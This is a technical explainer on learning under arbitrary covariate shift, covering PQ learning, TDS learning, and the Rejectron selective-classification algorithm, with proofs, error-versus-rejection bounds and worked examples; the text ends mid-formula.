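# Rejecting individual test points or whole test sets under arbitrary covariate shift

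## Why would a classifier need to refuse to answer?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an email or a medical scan, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "abnormal". A learning algorithm, or learner, builds the classifier from labeled examples. Most of the theory of how well this works assumes that later inputs come from the same source as those examples, but in practice they often don't. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because its training data contained none. Inputs can also come from an opponent. In another of the paper's examples, spammers produce endless variations of explicit images that evade filters.

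Two models of learning, PQ learning and testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), give guarantees for such situations by letting the learner decline to answer.

### The terms

The training inputs come from the training distribution P, and the inputs the classifier receives in use come from the test distribution Q. *Covariate shift* means that P and Q differ but the same rule labels the inputs of both. For example, an X-ray showing a broken rib gets the same label in every hospital, even if one hospital sees far more broken ribs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that under US law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so the same rule applies at training and test time. The assumption fails if the law changes in between.

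The *concept class* C is the set of candidate rules that the learner considers. On a line, C might contain all thresholds (label 1 below some number t, label 0 from t upwards) or all intervals (label 1 between a and b, label 0 outside). A *halfspace* extends the idea of a threshold to d coordinates by labelling each point according to which side of a hyperplane it lies on. For example, a spam filter is a halfspace if it gives each word a score and flags every message whose total passes a cut-off. A halfspace is *homogeneous* if its hyperplane passes through the origin.

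The *VC dimension* v measures how rich C is by the largest number of points that rules in C can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but given two points, no threshold can label the left one 0 and the right one 1, so v = 1. Intervals have v = 2, and halfspaces in d coordinates have v = d + 1.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means finding a rule in C with the fewest errors on a labelled sample. For thresholds with clean labels, this only requires putting t between the highest point labelled 1 and the lowest point labelled 0. When P = Q and some rule in C is exactly right, ERM on n examples gives an error of about v/n, up to logarithmic factors. The drawback is running time, since ERM is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution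 Shift*.

The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If P is a fair die and Q is a die that always shows six, the distance is 5/6, because six has probability 1/6 under P and 1 under Q. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The setting is *realizable* if one rule in C labels all training and test data correctly, and *agnostic* if no such rule need exist. The usual measure in the agnostic setting is the *joint error* λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that a single rule in C attains. A small version of an example from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how large λ can get. Twelve points lie in a row. The test inputs are spread evenly over the odd-numbered points, all with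 label 1, and the training inputs are spread evenly over the even-numbered points, all with label 0. One threshold fits the training data perfectly and another fits the test data perfectly, but none does well on both. One of several best compromises labels only the first point 1, which gives training error 0 and test error 5/6, so λ = 5/6.

### Why no classifier can answer everywhere

Suppose the training distribution P sits on a single point. However many examples the learner collects, it learns only the label of that point. Let C be the class of thresholds, and let the point be 0.2 with label 1. Thresholds at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 both fit this data. Now let the test distribution Q sit on 0.8. The two rules disagree there, so either answer is wrong under one of them, and a coin flip is wrong half the time. The class is very simple and the setting is realizable, but the training data doesn't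 determine the label at 0.8.

Partial overlap between P and Q doesn't help a classifier on inputs outside the overlap. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an example with four points in the plane, u, −u, v and −v, and the class of homogeneous halfspaces. P is uniform over u and −u, and Q is uniform over all four points. The labels of u and −u give no information about the labels of v and −v. However a classifier labels v and −v, at least one of those labels is wrong for some halfspace that fits the training data, giving an error of at least 1/4 under Q. Refusing to answer on v and −v avoids these errors without rejecting any inputs from P.

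One might hope to escape by assuming that a good joint rule exists, or by giving the learner unlabelled inputs from Q. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that neither is enough, even in combination. Their construction uses thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1. The training labels are 1 nearly everywhere, except for a short stretch near the top where they are 0; above the stretch they are 1 again. All test inputs lie above the stretch, in between the training points there and never on them. Consider two possible truths:

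- All test inputs have label 1. A threshold at the very top then fits them, and its only training errors lie in the short stretch.
- All test inputs have label 0. A threshold at the bottom of the stretch then fits them, and its only training errors lie above the stretch.

Either way λ is small and covariate shift holds. The learner receives exactly the same data in both cases, and any classifier it returns has test errors in the two cases that sum to 1. So for every learner and every sample size there is a labelling under which, with probability at least 1/2, the classifier is wrong on at least half of Q. (The labelling rule here lies slightly outside C. The one-point example shows that a rule inside C wouldn't save the learner either.)

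### The repeated error, and why the selector needs to see test inputs

All of the examples so far put test inputs where P has zero probability. Goldwasser and colleagues give a different argument that holds even when P covers every input. A fixed classifier may err on only 0.1% of inputs drawn from P, but an adversary who finds one of those errors can fill the test set with copies of it and raise the error rate to 100%. More training data makes errors rarer and harder to find, but the adversary needs only one. The same thing can happen without an adversary. For example, a new disease may produce a cluster of similar scans that look normal individually and are suspicious only as a group.

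Letting the classifier abstain does not by itself solve this problem. The *selector* is the part of the learner's output that decides where the classifier may answer. If the learner fixes the selector before seeing any test inputs, the adversary can look for an error in the region where the classifier still answers.

For intervals on a line, a classifier that answers on almost all of P nearly always makes errors on which Q could concentrate. Suppose we cut the line into a million cells with equal probability under P and draw a thousand training examples, all with label 0. The true rule might label everything 0, or it might label one cell 1 that the sample missed. Suppose also that the learner must refuse at most 1% of inputs from P, and must be wrong on at most 1% of them if the true rule is 0 everywhere and Q = P. Then it has to answer 0 on at least 98% of the line. If we instead pick a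 random cell to be the only one labeled 1 and put all of Q inside it, the training sample almost certainly looks the same, so the learner behaves the same and on average gives a wrong answer on about 98% of Q.

With unlabelled test inputs, the learner can see that many test points fall in a cell where no training point fell. It can't tell whether their label is 0 or 1, but it can refuse to answer in that cell, which rejects only one millionth of P. For the case where all training labels are 0, Goldwasser and colleagues' general rule is to reject any region that contains more than k test points and no training points, and to answer 0 elsewhere. The true interval contains no training points, so the learner rejects it if it contains more than k test points and otherwise makes at most k errors.

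A learner for threshold functions doesn't need test inputs, because it is uncertain only in the gap between the highest 1 and the lowest 0 in its sample. It can refuse to answer in that gap and be right everywhere else, whatever the test distribution Q is. This doesn't work for intervals, because a small positive region could lie in any of the many gaps between training points. In general, the learner needs both the option to reject and a sample of unlabelled test inputs, and Kalai and Kanade describe both as provably necessary for the PQ guarantee.

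The method needs test inputs, so it suits data that arrives in batches. When each input needs an immediate answer, the selector can still run afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running it daily over an image filter's decisions and sending the rejected images to a human for inspection. Sometimes only unlabelled inputs are available. One of their examples is private messages on an online platform, which privacy rules may forbid anyone to label.

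### What earlier theory did instead

Before these models, researchers mostly kept the demand that the classifier answer everywhere and restricted Q.

One common restriction bounds the density ratio, requiring that Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) for every input x and some constant M. Any set of inputs then has at most M times as much probability under Q as under P, so with M = 5, an error of 1% under P can become at most 5% under Q. This rules out the repeated error by assumption, since Q can no longer concentrate where P has almost no probability. It also justifies *importance weighting*, where the learner weights each training error by Q(x)/P(x) to get an unbiased estimate of the test error.

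Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove that the method can succeed when the ratio is bounded, but note that in practice it often isn't. The ratio is unbounded even for two normal distributions with equal spread and different means. In one of their simulations, with mixtures of normal distributions in the plane, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points when the training data had 0.3 times the spread of the test data, but learning succeeded fairly quickly at 0.75 times the spread. When the training data is much narrower than the test data, a handful of extreme training points carry nearly all the weight and determine which rule the learner picks. The paper extends its guarantees to unbounded ratios, provided that the average squared weight is finite, but that is still an assumption about Q. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness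 of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, and with a small class that fits the test data perfectly, the number of samples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

The other line of work bounds the test error by a distance between P and Q. Total variation distance is a poor choice here, because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts differences on sets of inputs that no rule in C could ever get wrong. The *discrepancy distance*, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced, looks only at where two rules in C disagree. For binary labels it is

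$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)=\sup_{f_1,f_2\in C}\left|\Pr_{x\sim P}[f_1(x)\neq f_2(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[f_1(x)\neq f_2(x)]\right|.$$

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that amounts to the following (they write the distance as half of a "divergence"). For every rule h in C,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

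To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that attains λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the probability under Q that h and h* disagree. That probability is at most disc(P,Q) larger than the probability that they disagree under P. Two rules can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so the probability under P is at most err_P(h) plus the training error of h*. The training and test errors of h* add up to λ.

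In the twelve-point example, the bound is exact but useless. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and because training and test points alternate, the probability of any interval differs by at most 1/6 between P and Q. The discrepancy is therefore only 1/6, even though the total variation distance between P and Q is 1. The rule that labels everything 0 has no training error, and the bound on its test error is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which is also its actual test error.

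The discrepancy in this bound is hard to compute, because its definition takes a supremum over all pairs of rules in C. Klivans, Patel and colleagues report that computing it takes exponential time even for halfspaces. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) gave what they describe as the first proof that the problem is hard in general, and they note that no earlier work on such distances led to polynomial-time guarantees. Sample size is not the obstacle, since an estimate from unlabelled data converges at a rate that depends on the VC dimension. The bound also includes λ, which depends on test labels that the learner doesn't have. Even if a user could compute the whole bound, a large value would show only that the classifier may be bad on Q.

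### Two ways to abstain

In that case, the learner can abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning, in which the learner returns a classifier and a selector that decides, for each input, whether the classifier may answer. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced TDS learning, in which the learner examines the whole unlabelled test set and either rejects it or returns a classifier with low error on Q. A hospital with a PQ learner would get answers on most familiar-looking scans and send the rejected ones to a radiologist, while a hospital with a TDS learner would find out whether to use the system on its patients at all. In the realizable setting, the only assumption either model makes about how Q relates to P is that they share a labelling rule.

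## What do the two kinds of rejection promise?

In each definition below, one unknown rule f in C labels every input. The learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from P and unlabelled inputs drawn independently from Q. An unlucky sample can mislead any learner, so each definition allows failure with a small probability δ.

### The three definitions

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning in 2020. The learner outputs a selective classifier (h, g). The hypothesis h gives every input a label, and the selector g gives an input the value 1 if h may answer there and 0 if the input should be rejected. For every Q and every f in C, a PQ learner must satisfy both of these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

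$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\left[h(x)\neq f(x)\text{ and }g(x)=1\right]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{(accuracy)}$$

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\left[g(x)=0\right]\le\eta\qquad\text{(rejection rate)}$$

The probability in the accuracy condition is the selective error. Either condition is trivial without the other, since a selector that rejects everything makes no errors and one that accepts everything has a rejection rate of zero. The original definition limits the sum of the selective error and the rejection rate to a single number ε. It also requires the learner to run in polynomial time and use a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. The version with two separate limits, from *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), lets a user accept more rejections in return for fewer errors, or the reverse.

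A TDS learner, in the model that Klivans and colleagues introduced, has no selector. It either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a hypothesis h that answers everywhere. For every Q and every f in C, it must satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then h is wrong on at most ε of Q.
- Completeness: if Q = P, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

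Soundness limits how often the learner both accepts and outputs a bad hypothesis. It doesn't guarantee that an accepted hypothesis is probably good. With δ = 0.01, a learner that accepts some particular Q in only one run out of a hundred could output a bad hypothesis every time it accepts Q. Making δ smaller is also harder than in ordinary learning, where one can run the learner several times and keep the hypothesis that does best on fresh labelled data. Here no labels from Q are available, but Klivans and colleagues show how to make δ smaller without them.

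A TDS learner may accept a Q that is very different from P, as long as h is accurate on Q, so it doesn't have to test whether P and Q are equal. Such a test can take a number of samples exponential in the number of coordinates d, even in simple cases.

Completeness applies only when Q equals P exactly, which real data will hardly ever satisfy. Last month's patients and this month's differ at least a little, so a TDS learner could reject every real test set without breaking its guarantee. Goel and colleagues point out that earlier TDS algorithms can in fact reject a Q whose total variation distance from P is far smaller than ε. They therefore defined tolerant TDS learning, in which the learner must accept with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most θ. Setting θ = 0 gives the original completeness condition. The limit on the error after acceptance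 has its own symbol, γ, because it has to grow with θ.

| | PQ learning | TDS learning | Tolerant TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | h and a selector g | "reject", or h | "reject", or h |
| Limit on errors | h answers wrongly on at most ε of Q | after accepting, h is wrong on at most ε of Q | after accepting, h is wrong on at most γ of Q |
| Limit on rejection | g rejects at most η of P | must accept if Q = P | must accept if P and Q are within distance θ |

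The definitions also differ in which training distributions they cover. Goldwasser and colleagues require the PQ guarantee for every P, so their model is distribution-free. The original TDS definition fixes P in advance, for example as a Gaussian, as do the definitions of Goel and colleagues. Either model can be defined for a fixed P or for every P, and Klivans, Patel and colleagues state both for arbitrary P.

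### Why PQ learning limits rejections under P

A user of a PQ learner would like to know how many *test* points it will reject, but the definition limits rejections under P instead, because no learner can guarantee a low rejection rate under every Q. If the training data doesn't determine any of the labels under Q, as in the one-point threshold example, the only safe choice is to reject all of Q.

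Rejection still needs a limit, or the learner could reject everything. Limiting the rejection rate under P prevents this, because the learner must answer on nearly all inputs of the kind it trained on. It can still reject inputs that P rarely or never produces.

The rejection rate is also easy to check, because anyone can run the selector on held-out inputs from P or Q and count the rejections without labels. Counting the errors under Q would take labels from Q, so for errors the user has to rely on the proof.

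The limit η applies only to the average rejection rate over P, so the rejections can fall on any inputs. With η = 0.02, the selector could reject every member of a group that makes up 2% of the training distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this risk with software that classifies gender from photographs of faces. Commercial versions were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers had trained them on light-skinned ones. The paper advises against PQ learning in such cases, because rejecting some groups more often than others can also do harm. It recommends collecting more diverse training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

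The accuracy condition also has a gap, because it covers only errors under Q. If P and Q don't overlap, a selective classifier could satisfy both conditions and still answer wrongly on nearly all of P. One can close the gap by giving the learner a test sample that is half from P and half from Q, and running it with a limit of ε/2 on the sum of selective error and rejection rate. The selective error on the mixture is the average of the selective errors under P and Q, so those two errors add up to at most ε. The same method works for several test distributions. For example, a hospital that wants one selective classifier for itself and nine clinics can mix all ten distributions equally and use a limit of ε/10, so that the ten selective errors add up to at most ε.

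### How many test points can the selector reject?

Although no fixed limit on test rejections is possible, the limit under P gives a bound that depends on how far Q is from P:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[g(x)=0]\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)=0]+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q),$$

where d_TV is the total variation distance. The proof takes one step. "The selector rejects x" is an event, and the probabilities that P and Q give to an event differ by at most d_TV. If P = Q, the selector rejects at most η of the test points. If P and Q never overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound says nothing.

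This bound can be very loose when Q contains the same kinds of inputs as P in different proportions. Suppose 10% of the X-rays at the training hospital and 50% at a trauma clinic show a broken rib, and that X-rays with broken ribs look alike in both places, as do those without. The total variation distance is 0.4, so with η = 0.02 the bound allows the selector to reject 42% of the clinic's X-rays. This seems far too pessimistic, because the clinic has no unfamiliar X-rays.

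Goldwasser and colleagues give a second bound for this situation. For any number Λ ≥ 0,

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\left[g(x)=0\text{ and }Q(x)\le\Lambda P(x)\right]\;\le\;\Lambda\cdot\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)=0].$$

We can prove this by adding up Q(x) over all rejected inputs x with Q(x) ≤ ΛP(x). Each term is at most ΛP(x), and the values of P(x) over these inputs add up to at most the rejection rate under P.

At the trauma clinic, an X-ray with a broken rib is five times as likely as at the training hospital, and any other X-ray is less likely. So Λ = 5 bounds the likelihood ratio for every input, and the selector rejects at most 5 × 2% = 10% of the clinic's X-rays. η alone can't guarantee a smaller bound. If the 2% that the selector rejects under P all show broken ribs, they make up a fifth of the broken-rib X-rays. The selector then rejects a fifth of the broken-rib X-rays at the clinic too, which is 10%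 of all the clinic's X-rays.

When some inputs exceed the ratio Λ, the selector may reject all of them. Adding their probability gives a bound on all test rejections:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[g(x)=0]\;\le\;\Lambda\cdot\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)=0]+\Pr_{x\sim Q}[Q(x)>\Lambda P(x)].$$

This bound holds for every Λ at once, so one can pick the Λ that makes it smallest. Earlier theory of covariate shift also used the ratio Q(x)/P(x), but its accuracy guarantee required assuming that the ratio was bounded. Here a large ratio can cause more rejections but doesn't affect the limit on selective error, and the learner never needs to know the ratio.

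### An adversary who knows the classifier

In the PQ model, an adversary may choose Q knowing P, f and the learning algorithm. But the adversary must choose Q before the learner draws its training sample, so Q can't depend on h. The model therefore doesn't cover a spammer who finds an error in a finished filter and keeps exploiting it.

Goldwasser and colleagues cover this case with a *transductive* version of the model, where the guarantee is about one given batch of test points instead of future draws from a distribution. It works as follows:

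1. The learner draws n labelled examples from P and trains h.
2. Nature draws n original test points z₁, …, zₙ from P.
3. The adversary sees the training examples, the original test points, f, h and the learner's code, and replaces as many of the test points as it likes with inputs of its choice.
4. The learner sees the resulting test set without labels and chooses the selector g.

The adversary acts after h is fixed, so the learner can respond only by rejecting points. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out in advance which selector the learner would produce for each possible test set.

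The learner must again keep two quantities small, the share of points in the *modified* test set that h answers wrongly and the share of *original* test points that g rejects, including those the adversary has removed. The original points play the role of P, since the learner would have received them if nobody had interfered. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draws in steps 1 and 2, both shares must stay below their limits for every possible replacement at once. Knowing h doesn't help the adversary, because the guarantee covers the worst test set it could choose. The next section describes an algorithm that achieves this.

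A *false rejection* is a rejected test point that the adversary left unchanged. Every false rejection is an original test point that g rejects, so the share of false rejections is at most the rejection rate on the original points. The total share of rejected points is at most this rate plus the fraction of points the adversary replaced, which corresponds to the total variation distance.

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 images, a spammer has replaced 300 of them, and both limits are 2%. The filter then gives a wrong answer on at most 20 images. It rejects at most 20 of the 700 untouched images and at most 320 images overall. Whether a rejection counts as false depends only on where the image came from, so g can reject one of the spammer's images without making a false rejection, even if h would have labelled it correctly.

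Goel and colleagues use a variant that limits only false rejections and ignores the original points the adversary removed. They also note that this kind of adversary is interesting mainly in the realizable setting. When an adversary picks the test points, there is no test distribution, so something else has to connect the test labels to the training labels.

### One test set under all three models

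Suppose that 90% of a hospital's new scans come from the same distribution P as its training scans. The other 10% form a new cluster, which has probability 0.1 under Q and 0 under P. No other event has a larger difference, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.1. Suppose also that the hospital has 10,000 new scans and that ε = η = 0.02, and ignore random fluctuations and the failure probability δ.

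A PQ learner answers wrongly on at most 200 scans. By the first bound, it rejects at most 2% + 10% = 12% of all scans, or 1,200. The second bound lowers this slightly, to 1,180. Familiar scans satisfy Q(x) = 0.9 · P(x), so the familiar scans the learner rejects make up at most 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% of all scans, and the cluster adds at most 10%. The hospital therefore gets at least 8,620 correct answers and can pass the rejected scans to a radiologist. The learner can safely answer on the cluster instead of rejecting it if all the rules in C that fit the training data give the same answers there.

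A TDS learner with ε = 0.02 may reject all 10,000 scans, because Q differs from P. In some cases it must reject with high probability. Suppose two rules in C agree on every scan that P can produce but give opposite labels throughout the cluster. The learner gets the same data whichever rule is true. Any hypothesis h mislabels each scan in the cluster under one rule or the other, so its error rates on Q under the two rules add up to at least 10%, and one of them is at least 5%. Whenever the learner accepts, its hypothesis therefore exceeds the 2% error limit under at least one rule. Soundness allows this with probability at most δ for each rule, so the learner can accept with probability at most 2δ. When it rejects, the hospital gets no answers, even for the 9,000 scans that look just like its training data.

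A tolerant TDS learner with θ = 0.1 must accept the whole test set. The hospital then gets an answer for every scan, including the 1,000 in the cluster. The learner may be guessing on those, so γ has to be larger than 0.02 if both of the rules above are possible. If the cluster grew to 11% of the scans, the distance would exceed θ and the learner could again reject the whole set.

### Errors among the answered points

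When a TDS learner accepts, it answers every test point, so an error limit of 2% means that at most 2% of its answers are wrong. In PQ learning, the selective error is a share of *all* test points, and the error rate among the answers is higher:

$$\text{error rate among answered points}=\frac{\text{selective error}}{1-\text{rejection rate under }Q}.$$

In the hospital example this makes little difference. The selector rejects at most 11.8% of the scans, so at most 0.02/0.882, or about 2.3%, of the answers are wrong. But suppose the proportions were reversed, with 10% of the scans familiar and 90% from the new cluster. The learner could then reject 9,020 of the 10,000 scans and answer the other 980. The limit on selective error would still allow 200 wrong answers, about 20% of those given. If all the scans came from the new cluster, the learner could reject 9,800, answer 200, and get all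 200 wrong.

A user can see when this might be happening, because measuring the rejection rate requires no labels. If the selector rejects 90% of a batch, keeping errors to at most 2% of the answers requires a selective error of at most 0.002, so the user has to run the learner with a smaller ε and more data.

No learner could guarantee a low error rate among the answered points, even for classes as simple as intervals on a line. Suppose all training labels are 0, and nearly all test points lie in a dense cluster where no training point fell. The cluster might be the interval that f labels 1, so the learner has to reject it. But the true interval might instead be a tiny cell among the training points that contains one test point in 100,000, with all the others in the cluster. A sample of 1,000 test points will most likely miss the cell, so the learner has no reason to reject that cell rather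 than any other. It can't reject them all without rejecting most of P. It therefore answers 0 there, and every answer it gives under Q is wrong, even though its selective error is only 0.001%.

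## How can a learner choose which test points to reject?

A natural rule is to reject every test point whose label the training data does not determine. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this rule can reject every test point even when P = Q. For intervals on a line, this happens if all training labels are 0 and P has a continuous density, because a tiny positive interval could contain any test point and no training points.

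A learner that knew P and Q exactly could choose a small ε and reject each input x with P(x) < ε · Q(x). These inputs have total probability below ε under P. On all other inputs, Q(x) is at most P(x)/ε, so if h has error e under P, its selective error under Q is at most e/ε. But the learner has only samples, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it can't even distinguish P = Q from a P and Q that never overlap, unless the number of samples is around the square root of the number of possible inputs. With fewer, the samples probably contain no repeated inputs in either case. For inputs made of 100 yes/no features, the square root is 2⁵⁰, about a million billion.

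A learner can train a rule from C to separate training inputs from test inputs, then reject every point the rule places on the test side. This takes much less data but misses some dangerous points. Suppose C is the class of halfspaces and a dense cluster of test points lies between the positive and negative training points. No halfspace can contain the cluster without also containing some training points, so the learner can't reject the cluster alone. But the cluster's label is undetermined, because a boundary on either side of it fits the training data equally well.

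### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, searches directly for such alternative boundaries. It takes n labelled training examples, n unlabelled test points and a number ε, and works as follows:

1. Run ERM on the training examples to get h. In the realizable setting h makes no training errors. It stays the same from here on.
2. Among all rules in C that agree with h on every training point, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test points still accepted.
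3. If c disagrees with h on more than εn of them, reject every input where c and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

Any rule c that agrees with h on the training points could be the true rule. If it were, h would be wrong wherever the two differ, so Rejectron refuses to answer there if that single rule differs from h on more than an ε fraction of the test set. This threshold, applied in step 3, stops Rejectron from rejecting everything, because a point isn't rejected just because the training data leave its label undetermined.

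The selector consists of h and the rules c₁, …, c_T from the T rounds that led to a rejection. It accepts an input if c₁, …, c_T all give it the same label as h, so it also works on inputs that weren't in the test sample. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues noted that comparing rules by where they disagree was already common in other areas of learning theory, such as active learning.

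### How ERM finds the alternative rule

Goldwasser and colleagues use an artificial data set to turn step 2, which maximizes disagreement with h, into an ERM problem, which minimizes errors. The data set contains n + 1 copies of each training point x, with label h(x), and one copy of each accepted test point x, with the opposite label 1 − h(x).

A rule c makes n + 1 errors on this data for every training point where it differs from h, and one error for every accepted test point where it agrees with h. Write D_train(c) and D_test(c) for the numbers of training points and accepted test points where c and h differ. If m test points are still accepted, then

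$$\text{errors}(c)=(n+1)\,D_{\text{train}}(c)+m-D_{\text{test}}(c).$$

Since m is the same for every c, ERM returns the rule with the largest value of D_test(c) − (n + 1) D_train(c). This value is 0 for h. It is at most n − (n + 1) = −1 for a rule that differs from h on any training point, because there are n test points. ERM therefore returns a rule that agrees with h on all the training points and contradicts it on as many accepted test points as possible, as step 2 requires.

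Each round that rejects points removes more than εn of the n test points, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds. With ε = 0.05, Rejectron rejects points in at most 19 rounds and then needs one more ERM call to confirm that the stopping condition holds. The artificial data set can have up to n(n + 2) examples, or about ten billion for n = 100,000, but an ERM routine that accepts weights needs only one weighted copy of each point.

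A more serious drawback is that usually no rule in C fits the flipped labels, so the ERM routine must handle noisy labels even if the original training data is clean. That can be much harder than fitting clean data. Kalai and Kanade later replaced this step with reliable learning, a weaker requirement. Newer PQ learners build the selector in other ways. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that fits h by polynomial regression and then uses a filtering procedure to produce the selector. Klivans and colleagues combine TDS learners run on separate regions of the input space.

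### Rejectron on intervals

Suppose P is uniform on the line from 0 to 1, and 100 training points lie evenly along it, all with label 0. Of the 100 test points, 60 lie in one gap between neighbouring training points, ten lie in another gap, and the remaining 30 are scattered with at most two in any gap. Let ε = 0.05, so an alternative rule must differ from h on more than five test points to cause a rejection. ERM returns the empty interval, which is in C, so h is 0 everywhere.

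In the first round, an alternative rule must assign the label 1 to some interval that contains no training point, so the interval has to fit inside one gap. The best choice covers the 60 test points, which is more than five, so Rejectron rejects that interval. In the second round, the best remaining interval covers the group of ten, and Rejectron rejects it too. In the third round, no interval covers more than two accepted test points, so Rejectron stops.

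Rejectron rejects 70 test points and answers 0 on the other 30. If the true rule labels the dense cluster 1, h is wrong on 60 test points, and the selector rejects all of them. If the true interval lies in one of the remaining gaps, h makes at most two errors. A fresh point from P falls in any given gap about 1% of the time, so the selector rejects about 2% of P. Rejectron's output here matches the rule for intervals described earlier (reject any gap with more than k test points, here with k = 5), although it wasn't designed specifically for intervals.

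Training labels can also make a dense cluster safe. Suppose instead that the training points between 0.4 and 0.6 have label 1 and the rest have label 0, and that a dense cluster of test points lies in a gap near 0.9. An interval that labels the cluster 1 must either miss the positive training points or cover the negative ones between 0.6 and 0.9, so it can't fit the training data. Rejectron therefore correctly labels the cluster 0. The training data leave labels undetermined only in the two gaps at the ends of the positive stretch.

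### Why few errors remain

The bound on errors holds because the true rule f is in C. Both f and h fit the training data perfectly, so they agree on every training point, and f is a possible choice for c in every round. If h were wrong on more than εn of the accepted test points, f would contradict h on all of them. Step 2 would then find f or another rule that contradicts h on at least as many, and Rejectron would continue. So when Rejectron stops, h is wrong on at most εn accepted test points.

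This half of the proof involves no probability. It holds for every training set with correct labels and every test set, including one chosen by an adversary who knows h.

Bounding the error on future inputs from Q takes an extra step, because the learner chose the selector using the test sample and may have overfitted to it. The selector depends on fewer than 1/ε rules from C, which limits how much it can overfit. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if ε is at least about √(v/n), up to logarithmic factors, the selective error under Q is at most 2ε with high probability.

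One NeurIPS reviewer worried that an adversary who can see h might also learn which inputs the selector accepts and pick ones that h misclassifies, leading to an arms race. The bound still holds within a single batch, because the learner computes the selector only after the batch arrives. If the learner reused an old selector, the repeated error could return, so an image filter would have to run Rejectron again on each new batch.

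### Why few points from P are rejected

Rejectron never rejects a training point, because every alternative rule c it finds agrees with h on all of them. It should rarely reject a fresh point from P either, since that point comes from the same distribution. In principle, though, the alternative rules could agree with h on the training points and still make Rejectron reject nearly everything else, as happens when a learner rejects every point with an open label. The proof has to show that this can't happen with fewer than 1/ε alternative rules.

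Suppose we draw 2n points from P and split them at random into n training points and n fresh points, and that a fixed region contains s of the 2n points. The first of these s points lands in the fresh half with probability 1/2, and each later one does so with probability less than 1/2, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that the region contains s fresh points and no training points is therefore at most 2⁻ˢ, which is less than one in a million for s = 20.

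But Rejectron chooses its region after seeing the data, so we have to add up this probability over all the regions it could choose. A standard result called Sauer's lemma limits their number. It implies that the rules in a class of VC dimension v can label 2n points in at most (2n)ᵛ different ways. The region depends on h and on the T alternative rules, so these can pick out at most (2n)^{v(T+1)} different subsets of the 2n points. The total probability of failure is then at most

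$$(2n)^{v(T+1)}\cdot 2^{-s}.$$

Setting this equal to δ gives s = v(T + 1) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ). Since T + 1 is at most 2/ε, with probability at least 1 − δ the selector rejects at most this share of the fresh points:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2v}{\varepsilon}\log_2(2n)+\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The 1/ε factor comes from the number of rounds. In the interval example, each round rejects at most one gap. When the training points are random rather than evenly spaced, the largest gap usually has probability about (ln n)/n under P. There are fewer than 1/ε rounds, so together they reject at most about (ln n)/(εn) of P, which has the same form as the general bound.

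The argument covers every region Rejectron could choose, so the bound still holds if an adversary looks at the fresh points before replacing some of them. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the adversary may also insert training examples, as long as their labels are correct, because such examples can rule out alternatives to f but never f itself. The learner only has to make more copies of each training point, so that one disagreement on the training data still outweighs the whole test set.

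### The trade-off between errors and rejections

A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rounds, and so more rejections. For a single batch, the error is at most ε, and the share of original points that Rejectron rejects is Õ(v/(nε)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. With v = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the two bounds are as follows.

| Limit on wrong answers, as a share of the batch (ε) | Limit on rejections, as a share of the original points |
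|---|---|
| 1% | 35% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.8% |

A hospital with plenty of radiologists might choose 2% and 18%, while a service with no one to handle rejected inputs might prefer the last row. The two limits are equal when ε is Õ(√(v/n)).

For PQ learning, where the guarantee is about future inputs from P and Q, the constants are larger. Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

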